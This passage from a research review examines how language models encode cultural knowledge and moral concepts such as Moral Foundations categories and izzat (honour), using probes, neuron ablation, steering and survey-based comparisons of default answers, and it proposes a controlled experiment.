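Accuracy also depends on the questions. The researchers made a second set from CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures drawn from Common Crawl. These questions are about more distinctive things, such as the Spanish cocktail of wine and fruit (sangria). On this set, accuracy for the United States in Llama 3.1 8B rose to 0.58, the highest of the ten countries included. Everyday questions about school or work often have answers that would suit many countries, so the decoder is less likely to mention a particular one.

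A low score can therefore have opposite causes. Algeria may score low because the model represents its culture weakly, and the United States because its culture is the default and goes unmarked. The same problem could affect a comparison of moral concepts. Fairness often goes unnamed in English, so a decoder might seldom mention it even if the model represented it clearly.

### Gods and heroes in 18 models

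Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, compared what a probe can read with what a model can say. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore motifs, such as the sun god and the household spirit, and listed a figure for each role in ten mythologies. They then gave 18 open models, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, three tests:

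- **Probe.** The model read a sentence that gave a figure's name and role but not its culture. A linear probe then had to identify the culture from the model's activity.
- **Multiple choice.** The researchers named a mythology and a role, and the model chose from the ten figures who fill that role in the ten mythologies.
- **Free generation.** The model had to produce the name itself. An answer counted as correct if the model got it right in at least three of five phrasings.

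Mean accuracy was 0.79 for the probes, 0.67 for multiple choice and 0.26 for free generation. Guessing would score about 0.10 on the first two. Larger models in the same family were better at producing names, but free generation remained less accurate than the probes in every model. Llama's free-generation accuracy rose from 0.09 with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.25 with 8 billion, while its probe accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

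The researchers sorted every combination of role and mythology by whether the probe identified the culture and whether the model produced the name:

| | Model produces the right name | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe identifies the culture** | "Preserved": 5–24% | "Decoding-suppressed": 51–76% |
| **Probe doesn't** | "Surface luck": 6% or less | "Representationally flat": 10–33% |

The ranges are across the 18 models. In every model, the largest group was cases where the probe succeeded but the model failed to produce the name, averaging 65%. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the failure is in readout rather than representation.

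The exact shares are uncertain. The two groups with wrong answers average 65% and 18%, or 83% together, but free-generation accuracy was 26%, so only 74% of answers should be wrong. The classification probably uses an earlier scoring of the answers. The main finding still holds, because if probes were right in 79% of cases and answers in 26%, the probe was right and the answer wrong in at least 53%.

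Spelling explains much of the probes' success. A simple classifier that saw only short letter sequences from the names, written in the Latin alphabet, identified the culture with an accuracy of 0.60. Väinämöinen, for example, looks Finnish even to someone who has never heard the name. The probes beat this baseline by 19 percentage points on average, and the margin was statistically significant for 17 of the 18 models, all except Gemma 4 E2B, which scored 0.61. For many of the figures in the top row of the table, the probe may have detected little more than how the name is spelled.

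### What the mythology tests leave open

The probe has to identify a culture from a name, while the free question requires the model to produce a name from a culture and a role. Many people could recognise Väinämöinen as Finnish without being able to say what he did. The multiple-choice test doesn't solve this problem, because only one option comes from the mythology in the question. A model can choose correctly by recognising which name is Finnish, without knowing the role.

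A model might know which mythology each name comes from but not which figure fills which role. It would then do well on the probe and on multiple choice but badly in free generation. The poor free generation would reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure to use knowledge the model has. A multiple-choice test with ten figures from the same mythology would help distinguish the two.

The wrong answers also look more like guesses than a strong default. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time, whereas a model that always defaulted to Zeus would have repeated the same answer. Chelombitko and colleagues describe the typical errors as refusals, hedges and other figures from the right mythology, so the models often identified the culture even when they missed the figure.

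Some questions also have several defensible answers. For example, the listed answer for the Norse sky god is Thor, although the researchers acknowledge that Odin was the chief sky god. For vaguer roles such as "repeated transformations", models almost never gave the listed answer. Multiple choice largely removes this ambiguity, which would widen the gap between the two scores even if readout worked perfectly.

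Models can also use information about cultures that a linear probe doesn't find in their activity. The two largest Gemma 4 models had a probe accuracy of only 0.69, but they answered about 95% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and had the best free-generation scores of all 18 models.

The researchers also tested which layer determines the answer. They took the vector from a prompt about one mythology, put it into a prompt about another, and checked whether the model now preferred the first mythology's name. This worked most often in the last quarter of the layers. That is largely expected, because by the last layer the vector at the end of the prompt determines the next token, so swapping it swaps the answer. The experiment shows where the answer becomes final, but not where a wrong answer originates.

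### Mythologies that break the expected order

Every model did best on Greek mythology in free generation, and Roman was second overall. The order was very different in multiple choice, where Japanese mythology came first with an accuracy of 0.78, followed by Indian at 0.74 and Greek at 0.73. Egyptian, Norse, Ukrainian and Mesopotamian all scored between 0.66 and 0.68. Chinese scored 0.61, and Roman and Finnish scored lowest, at 0.59 and 0.58.

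Roman mythology scores low even though it is not rare in English, most likely because models confuse it with Greek mythology. When models chose the wrong figure for a Roman role, they chose the Greek one 49% of the time, compared with about 11% if errors were random. At least two of the 27 roles list the same name for both mythologies (Prometheus for the theft of fire and Deucalion for the flood), but this overlap is too small to explain most of the confusion.

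English text often introduces Jupiter as the Roman Zeus. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, two features that always appeared together could merge into one direction, and something similar may happen to Greek and Roman gods. English text seldom presents Japanese figures as counterparts of someone else, which could be why models identify them more reliably. A concept can therefore be common in the training text and still be hard to distinguish from a related one. Izzat is rare, and it may also be hard to distinguish from "honour" because English text so often explains it with that word.

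### Why both findings can hold

*CulTrace* seems to show that models represent some cultures poorly, while the mythology study seems to show that they represent cultures well but fail to use the information. Much of the difference comes from what the studies measured. In *CulTrace*, Yu and colleagues averaged accuracy over all layers, so a culture that becomes readable only at layer 22 of 32 gets a low score. Chelombitko and colleagues reported accuracy at the best layer, so the same culture could get a high score. They also trained their probe on equal numbers of names from each mythology, which avoids the bias that a general-purpose decoder may have towards familiar cultures.

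The subject matter differs too. A god's name is short, distinctive and repeated in encyclopaedias, while everyday life, such as what children in Algeria eat at school, has no single name and far fewer written descriptions. A model could therefore identify a culture's gods easily but represent only vaguely how people there live.

The mythology study also left out the traditions most likely to be missing from a model, including those of sub-Saharan Africa, Native Americans and Polynesia. All ten mythologies it covered have written sources and academic books about them. The main problem may therefore be failure to produce the right name when a tradition is well documented, and missing representation when it is not. Chelombitko and colleagues accept that both problems could occur in the same model. They were discussing an earlier version of Yu and colleagues' work, which measured how far models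 mix less-documented cultures with dominant ones.

### Deleting culture neurons

Neither study shows that the information it reads affects the model's answers about everyday life. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this by finding neurons that seemed important for questions about culture and switching them off. Here a neuron is a single number inside a layer's attention module or perceptron. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$, the researchers scored each neuron $n$ as

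$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n}$$

This estimates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. Measuring the drop directly would have required switching off millions of neurons one at a time.

They calculated the scores on BLEnD questions about food, work and sport. To exclude neurons that merely help with multiple-choice tests, they subtracted the scores from a version with the questions removed. They also excluded neurons that mattered in a reading test where the answer was always a country's name. The remaining "culture-general" neurons made up less than 1% of the total. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off 8,087 of them had these effects:

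| Test | Intact model | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 25.0 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| Etiquette (NormAd) | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Values (World Values Survey) | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| Common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 20.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 50.0 |

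The BLEnD scores come from questions about education, family and holidays, which were not used to find the neurons. Suppressing the neurons lowered these scores by 21 to 30 points across six models. The models must therefore use these neurons to answer questions about culture, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The neurons are less specific to culture in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching them off cut the common-sense score from 76.7 to 52.0, while switching off random neurons cut it only to 72.8. Switching off the neurons also had mixed effects on the values score, which measures how close the model's prediction is to a country's most common survey answer. That score fell in four models but rose slightly in Phi-4 and Falcon3 10B.

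Yamamoto and colleagues then looked for neurons specific to one country. Switching off the neurons for Mexico usually hurt performance on questions about Mexico the most, with questions about Spain second on average. The top neuron for Iran was also active on questions about Azerbaijan. Related cultures therefore share some neurons, so a model could use what it has learned about one to answer questions about another. The pattern was less clear for etiquette, which suggests that a country's neurons encode facts about it more reliably than they encode its norms.

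Researchers disagree about where in the model this knowledge is. Yamamoto and colleagues found most of the culture neurons in the perceptrons of the early and middle layers. Yu and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder study of cultural representations by Zou, Jiao and Hu as evidence that disturbing deeper layers does the most damage. Both could be true if earlier layers retrieve facts and later ones select among them. But the disagreement may come from the methods, since Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce another study that had located culture neurons in the upper layers.

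### Steering with cultural features

Deleting neurons shows that a model uses the cultural information it has. *Steering*, or adding a direction to the model's activity as it writes, can show whether the model has information that it normally leaves out. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with features from sparse autoencoders.

The researchers collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half from CANDLE and half written by a language model. With the countries' names removed, a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B identified the country with a score of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. The researchers then selected the autoencoder features whose activity gave the most information about the country. One responded to olives and olive oil and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responded to tea and was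 active for 18 of the 22 countries.

Averaging the activity of these features over a country's statements gives a profile $p$ of the country. To steer towards a country, the researchers subtracted the average profile of the other countries and used the autoencoder's dictionary $D$ to turn the difference into a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, D\,(p_{\text{target}} - \bar{p}_{\text{others}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. In tests on creative writing prompts, when neither the prompt nor the steering indicated a country, 33.1% of responses were closest to the United States' profile and 26.9% to the United Kingdom's.

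The researchers then compared steering with simply telling the model "I am from" the country. Two language models judged pairs of responses, and a disagreement counted as a tie:

| Comparison with naming the country | Steering wins | Steering loses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the culture, steering alone | 48% | 24% |
| Rarity of the cultural details, steering alone | 53% | 17% |
| Faithfulness, steering and naming the country | 55% | not given |
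| Rarity, steering and naming the country | 59% | not given |

These results are for the best configuration, Gemma 2 9B with its smaller autoencoder. They are good evidence of failed readout, because a steering direction can strengthen an association but can't contain the names of dozens of dishes and festivals. If steering makes a model mention a rare Thai custom correctly, the model had probably already learned it. It is less certain how much better steering works than naming the country. For each country, the researchers chose the weakest steering that beat naming the country on their cultural score while keeping the text fluent. If they chose it using the same prompts as the comparison, the results are biased towards steering.

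The effect varied between countries. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3. For Egypt, steering alone won 5 and lost 11, but steering with a prompt that named the country won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the direction for Egypt carries relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country clearly enough on its own.

Egypt was also the only African country in the study, because the researchers kept only countries with at least 500 statements in CANDLE. Steering can't bring out knowledge a model never acquired, and the test excluded the countries where such gaps are most likely.

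### The language of the question

The language of a question can affect how much of its cultural knowledge a model uses in its answer, even when the question's meaning stays the same. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* compares asking a question in English with an added sentence such as "I live in Turkey" to asking it in Turkish without naming the country. A typical question was whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". Across seven models and four languages other than English, accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to handle many languages.

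Part of the gap may arise because the model processes Bengali or Turkish less well, since the two prompts differ in language as well as in whether they name the country. But adding one culturally specific word, such as a local dish or currency, closed most of the gap. That word doesn't contain information about which names are common in Turkey, so the model must already have had much of that information.

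When the researchers asked for short stories, prompts that named a country produced stories that were more alike and more stereotypical. Steering avoided much of this. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity on prompts without a cultural context from its activity on prompts with one, and added the difference, called a direction, while the model wrote. This made the stories more faithful to the culture and kept them as varied as before. A direction obtained from one language also worked in others, and one obtained from questions about names worked for questions about cities. This suggests that the model represents a culture independently of the prompt's language.

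Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They traced which features a small Gemma 2 model used to answer 50 questions, asked about seven countries and in seven languages or national varieties. They scored how much two paths through the model overlapped, from 0 to 1. English questions about South Korea and Mexico had an overlap of 0.17, while the same questions about South Korea asked in English and in Korean had an overlap of 0.01. The researchers conclude that the model stores cultural knowledge mainly in language-specific paths.

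Their data can't establish this, because an answer in Korean needs different output tokens from one in English, so the paths would differ even if both drew on the same fact. The overlaps are also erratic. For questions in Korean, the overlap was 0.50 between those about the United States and China, but 0.05 between those about the United States and Spain. Steering changes the model's output, so its success across languages is stronger evidence than low overlap between paths.

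The mythology study's results are consistent with a representation shared across languages and a readout that depends on the language of the question. Chelombitko and colleagues asked their questions in English and in a modern language associated with each mythology. Success on one phrasing predicted success on another much better when both were in the same language (a correlation of 0.57) than when they were in different languages (0.29). English worked better than Greek for Greek figures by 24 percentage points, while Finnish worked better than English for Finnish figures by 6. The Finnish difference may be noise, since two sets of English phrasings for Mesopotamian figures differed by 4 points.

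When a correct answer in either language was enough, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 26% to 34%. Asking more questions in English produced a smaller gain, so some of the improvement came from the change of language. Users could not get all of this benefit, because if they receive one name in English and another in Finnish, they don't know which is right.

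## How models encode moral concepts

Moral concepts are harder to identify than dishes or gods, which have names that researchers can count. Researchers who look for moral concepts inside models therefore often use the ready-made categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and fairness. Models encode these categories in English text, and OLMo-2 1B begins to do so very early in training. But the directions researchers find for these categories depend a good deal on the sentences they use, which makes it difficult to compare how clearly models represent fairness and a concept like izzat (honour).

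### When moral content becomes readable

Reblitz-Richardson examined 37 saved copies of OLMo-2 1B from its first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens. The study used linear probes on four kinds of sentence pair and, for comparison, a classifier that saw only the words:

| What differs within a pair | Example | Step where probes reach 70% | Probes at step 36,000 | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
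| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| The tone of an adjective | "excellent" / "terrible" | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| A mild word that changes the morality of an act | lied to "protect" / "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Morally loaded words become readable after about 2 billion training tokens, and the moral sense of milder words in context after about 10 billion. But sorting the four rows by the last column gives the same order, so the later rows may contain harder sentences rather than show a later stage in the model's development.

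There is better evidence that the finished model takes context into account. The mild-word pairs come in four types, based on whether the moral difference depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost no key words with the others. The probes averaged 85%, compared with 60% for a word-only classifier. Some of this success may come from tone, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty".

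The pairs also depend on one author's view of right and wrong. In one pair, a judge accepts a gift to free a prisoner, and the act counts as moral if the prisoner is innocent, though many people would call the gift a bribe either way.

The early onset is evidence only about common English words. A word that appears once per billion tokens has appeared only about twice by step 1,000. Repeating the experiment with rarer moral words would show whether they become readable later.

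### How well models separate the foundations

The six foundation directions that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-2 1B are distinct but share a component, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26. In the 7B version, the average was 0.19 to 0.24, depending on the layer.

These numbers depend on the choice of neutral sentences. In the main experiment, each concept had its own neutral sentences, each closely matched to the sentence it was paired with. When Reblitz-Richardson instead contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice that of the moral concepts.

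*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers many more models, with seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and a post-trained version of each. The researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenes for each of five foundations, leaving out liberty, and about 200 more for breaches of social convention. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. An AI model wrote most of the scenes by imitating an established set, and human experts reviewed them.

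To find the direction for a foundation, the researchers subtracted the model's average vector for the convention scenes from its average for the foundation's scenes, then rescaled the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{foundation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{convention}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{foundation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{convention}} \rVert}$$

They then tested the direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Each post gets a score, $v^\top h$, and the measure of separation is

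$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma}$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance the scores of non-moral posts would have to move to match the scores of posts about the foundation, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. A value of 1 means the two groups are about one standard deviation apart.

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation between posts about the foundation and non-moral posts, from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was usually the clearest, with a median of 0.39, and loyalty the least clear, at 0.24. These gaps are small, although the researchers describe the foundations as highly separable. In a typical base model, a random post scored higher than a random non-moral post 61% of the time if it was about authority and 56% if it was about loyalty, against 50% by chance. The figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they are probably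 a little too high.

Reblitz-Richardson's probes reached 100% on the same foundations. The models and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the test material. Those probes were tested on short sentences much like their training sentences, whereas the Reddit posts are untidy writing by real people.

Models separate some foundations from each other very poorly. In all 14 models, the separation between loyalty and authority was only 0.06 to 0.27. Izzat involves both and has no category of its own in the theory. These categories are a poor tool for finding it if a model barely distinguishes loyalty to one's family from obedience to one's father.

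Neither study found the theory's division between care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted split with the nine other ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three, and it never ranked above fourth. With only ten possible splits, even ranking first would happen by chance one time in ten, so the test can't meet the usual 5% standard. It gives no sign of the predicted grouping, but it could have missed a weak one.

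In OLMo-2 1B, care grouped with sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this grouping to the statistics of the training text but did not measure them. The training data for the OLMo models is public, so researchers could check whether language about care occurs more often with language about sanctity than with language about fairness.

Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 scenes that psychologists had written and validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for *different* foundations from the original sentences had a similarity of about 0.41 at a nearby layer. Noise accounts for some of the mismatch, because there were only five scenes per foundation. Even so, the mismatch raises a serious problem for comparing concepts. If one person wrote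 the sentences about fairness and another wrote those about izzat, the two directions might differ mainly because of how each person writes.

### Testing the foundations with noise

Since all six probes reached 100% accuracy, Reblitz-Richardson also compared how much noise each could tolerate. For one foundation at one layer, the test works like this:

1. Run 32 moral sentences and their 32 neutral counterparts through the model, record the layer's vectors, and train a probe to tell them apart.
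2. Measure the probe's accuracy on eight new pairs.
3. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry of the test vectors and measure accuracy again, without retraining the probe. Do this ten times and take the average.
4. Repeat step 3 with noise levels of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
5. Record the lowest level at which average accuracy falls below 60%, called the *critical noise*. If accuracy never falls that far, record the highest level tested.

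In OLMo-2 1B, the results for the six foundations, averaged over layers, ranged from 3.8 to 5.6. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, for example 3.5 to 8.0 for care and 3.6 to 8.6 for sanctity. In OLMo-2 7B, the averages ranged from 6.9 for fairness to 14.7 for loyalty, again with overlapping intervals, so there is no reliable sign that these models encode any foundation more robustly than the others.

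With only 16 test sentences per foundation, the test can detect only large differences. A single sentence changes accuracy by 6 percentage points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. The sentences are all in English. Claude wrote them from handwritten examples, so they may miss the less conventional cases of each foundation.

Comparisons of noise tolerance also have to account for the size of the vectors. In OLMo-2 1B, vectors in late layers are about eight times as large as in early layers, so the same amount of noise disturbs them less. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but only about twice as much after Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the vectors. Comparing English sentences about fairness with Urdu sentences about izzat would need the same correction if the model's vectors differ in size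 between the two languages.

### From moral directions to answers

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested whether the foundation directions affect answers by adding them to the activity of all 14 models while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. The amount added ranged from −20% to +20% of the vector's usual length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added.

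Many of the effects were small. The slopes for Llama 3.1 8B imply that the strongest push changed a score by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale in the base model and 0.28 points after post-training. For Mistral 7B, the changes were about 0.03 and 0.52. The researchers used the layer where each direction had the strongest roughly linear effect. They tracked only the score for the matching foundation, so they would not have seen whether a push towards care also raised the score for fairness.

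Researchers also pushed the models from authority towards care while the models answered a different questionnaire about values. Answers moved the way moral psychology predicts in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The models' descriptions of their own politics moved the predicted way in only 4 of the 14 models.

To see what the foundation directions consist of, the researchers found the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction in four of the models. They searched 50,000 web documents from FineWeb for passages that strongly activated these features. An AI model described each feature, and human annotators corrected about 8% of the descriptions. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, care had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Pushing along the ten features together usually had a stronger effect than pushing along the original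 direction.

Some of the labels are less convincing. One "authority" feature responds to polite, expert advice, such as a passage about dealing with clutter. The researchers could not confidently assign any feature to loyalty. They blame the small sample of documents, though autoencoders also tend to miss rarer concepts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, two sanctity features concern the religious and moral education of Christian children. This hints that the model learned about sanctity largely from Christianity, but the search used FineWeb, which is in English, and Hindi or Arabic text might have turned up different features.

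All the base models already had these representations, and post-training changed them in ways that differed between developers. Separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but it fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering became more effective in the smaller Llama and Mistral models and two to four times less effective in the Qwen models.

Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about a foundation scored lower than non-moral posts at 33% of layers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. After post-training, this happened at 4% of layers. A comparison of two populations' concepts could therefore give different results before and after post-training, even though the pretraining text is the same.

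Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the clearest encoding of the base models, with an average separation of 0.59. This is some evidence against a simple link between a developer's country and how well its models encode categories devised by American psychologists.

### Features shared between languages

The moral probes above all use English. Whether they would work in Urdu or Arabic depends on how far a model shares its concepts between languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features specific to one of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of tokens in each language that activated it. They rescaled the 15 shares to add up to 1 and computed the entropy:

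$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k$$

This measure is 0 if the feature activates for only one language, and $\ln 15$, or about 2.7, if it activates equally for all 15. The researchers then kept features that were active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, but less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers.

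By contrast, features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues say this supports the view that models first convert text into a representation shared across languages and later convert the result back into a particular language. They also found that strengthening a language's features could make the model write in that language.

The study does not look at moral concepts, and its method would miss most of them. It keeps only features that are active on at least a tenth of all Hindi tokens, and these are more likely to track grammar or script than a concept like honour. The Hindi word for honour, *izzat*, is far too rare for a feature that tracks it to pass this filter.

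A representation shared across languages could make izzat either clearer or less clear. A model that combined what it learned from Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and English would have many more examples of the concept than the count in any one language suggests, but it might also merge the Hindi इज़्ज़त with the English "honour". Researchers could test this by giving the model Hindi sentences about izzat and English sentences about knights and duels, then checking which features respond to only one set.

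### Categories from a theory and concepts from a population

These studies compare categories such as care and sanctity, rather than what people in Ohio mean by fairness and what people in Lahore mean by izzat (honor). So a model could separate all six moral foundations perfectly after learning about them only from Americans.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, claims that models trained on imbalanced multilingual data have "richer, more robust representations" of Western concepts than of non-Western ones. It cites *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a paper on using language models to analyze non-English content. Poor analysis of Urdu text wouldn't show that a model encodes izzat weakly, because the model might handle Urdu badly whatever the topic.

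Naseem also credits "circuit analysis" with the finding that models encode individualism and rights robustly and collectivist values more weakly. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together perform some task. Naseem cites *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024), but that paper compared models' survey answers with those of real people in Egypt and the United States, which is evidence about outputs rather than circuits. Naseem's claim may be right, but these two citations don't establish it.

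### A direct test

Comparing fairness with izzat alone couldn't settle the question, because the two differ in frequency, population and language all at once. Researchers would need common and rare concepts from each population. For example:

| | Probably common in the training text | Probably rarer |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking origin | Fairness | Sportsmanship |
| South Asian origin | Karma | Izzat |

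If only frequency matters, the model should encode karma more clearly than sportsmanship. If it encodes both South Asian concepts less clearly than their frequency predicts, something else must be involved, such as who wrote the text. With several dozen concepts from five or six populations, researchers could estimate both effects:

$$\text{clarity}_i = a + b \log n_i + c_{\text{population}(i)} + e_i$$

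Here $n_i$ is how often concept $i$ appears in the training text, $b$ is the effect of frequency, $c$ is whatever difference between populations remains after accounting for frequency, and $e_i$ is the error.

The test needs a model with public training data, such as one of the OLMo models. Researchers would search the data for every spelling of izzat in every script, then have native speakers read a random sample of the matches. If the search found 60,000 matches and 15% of the sample meant honour rather than a man's name, the corrected count would be 9,000. The readers would also mark passages where izzat explains what someone does but the word never appears. This second estimate would be rough, but a 50% error matters little on a logarithmic scale when some concepts are thousands of times more frequent than others.

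Native speakers would write pairs of sentences in which only one involves the concept and neither names it. For izzat, one pair might be "They returned the ring because the neighbours had begun to talk" and "They returned the ring because the stone had come loose". The probe should also have to distinguish izzat from similar concepts. A shopkeeper who gives a refund because the neighbours have begun to talk is protecting a reputation, but not necessarily the family's honour.

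Because directions depend so much on the sentences, every writer should also write about a concept that all the populations share, such as theft. If the directions for theft differ between groups of writers as much as those for fairness and izzat do, the difference probably comes from writing style.

The test sets should be much larger than those in the existing studies. If two probes are each about 90% accurate, testing each on 16 sentences can reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it is at least about 21 percentage points. With 200 sentences each, a difference of 6 points is detectable.

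**Checking for word form and translation.** Reblitz-Richardson describes three checks for whether a probe depends on particular words, but did not run them. They involve keeping all sentences with a given word out of the training set, testing on paraphrases, and swapping in misleading words. For izzat, researchers should run all three, and should also test every sentence in both its original language and a careful human translation. The combination of results would help to identify the cause:

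| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Izzat is less clear than fairness in both Urdu and English | The model encodes izzat less clearly |
| Both concepts are less clear in Urdu than in English | The model processes Urdu less well |
| Izzat is clear in Urdu but not in English | The translation lost part of the concept, or the model encodes it mainly in Urdu |
| The probe can't distinguish izzat from European ideas of honour | The model has merged the two concepts |

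**Measuring clarity.** Besides accuracy, researchers should measure noise tolerance, with the noise scaled to the size of the vectors. They could check whether the model builds izzat from more common concepts by adapting a calculation that Reblitz-Richardson used for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The calculation finds how much of the dilemma's direction $d$ lies in the plane formed by the directions for its two foundations:

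$$S = \lVert \text{proj}_{\text{plane}}(d) \rVert^2$$

At the best layer, an average of about 12% of a dilemma's direction came from its pair of foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. Part of the rest came from style, since the dilemmas were brief stories and the other sentences were plain statements. The same calculation for izzat would show how much of its direction comes from the directions for family, reputation and shame.

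To test whether the model uses the izzat direction, researchers would then remove it from the model's activity and ask the model why a family in Lahore broke off an engagement. For comparison, they would separately remove the directions for reputation and fairness, and several random directions of the same size. Native speakers would rate the explanations without knowing which direction was missing. If removing izzat made explanations of the broken engagement worse but not explanations of an unfair exam, the model must use that direction for questions about honour. If a probe could read izzat easily but removing it changed nothing, the model would probably be using some other representation.

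All of this would establish only a correlation between frequency and clarity. To test for cause, researchers could continue training three copies of the same model, each on the same number of extra passages. One copy would get passages about izzat by people who live by it, another would get passages about it by outsiders, and the third would get unrelated text. If both kinds of passage made the concept equally clear, the number of examples would be what matters. If only the insiders' passages helped the model distinguish izzat from reputation, a large corpus of outsiders' reports would not make up for a lack of writing by insiders.

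## Whose values appear in models' default answers

Anyone can ask a commercial model a survey question, whereas probes and steering require access to a model's internal activity. A *default answer* is a model's answer to a question about values when the prompt names no country or person. Studies since 2023 have mostly found that default answers are closest to those of people in rich English-speaking and Western European countries. This broad pattern is fairly robust, but it is weak evidence of how clearly a model encodes concepts such as fairness or izzat (honour).

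### Comparing a model with a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set out a procedure that several later studies adapted. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. The procedure has three steps:

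1. Put each question to the model as written and record the probability it gives each option. Researchers who can't see the probabilities ask the same question many times and count the answers.
2. For each country, calculate the share of respondents who chose each option.
3. Score the similarity between the model's distribution and the country's, and average the scores over all questions.

Durmus and colleagues scored similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ is the model's distribution, $Q$ is the country's and $M$ is the average of the two, then

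$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad \text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\text{JSD}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no options in common. One survey question asks whether men make better business executives than women do. Suppose the answers were as follows (the figures are invented):

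| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5% | 10% | 45% | 40% |
| Country A | 5% | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| Country B | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

For country A, the average distribution $M$ is 5%, 15%, 45% and 35%. Options on which the model and the country agree contribute nothing, so the model's sum is

$$0.10 \log_2 \frac{0.10}{0.15} + 0.40 \log_2 \frac{0.40}{0.35} \approx 0.019$$

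The country's sum is about 0.016. Adding half of each sum gives a JSD of 0.017. The square root of that is 0.13, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.87. The same calculation for country B gives a similarity of 0.50.

This measure ignores the order of the options. If a model always answered "agree strongly", its similarity would be 0 both to a country where everyone answered "agree" and to one where everyone answered "disagree strongly". Some researchers therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

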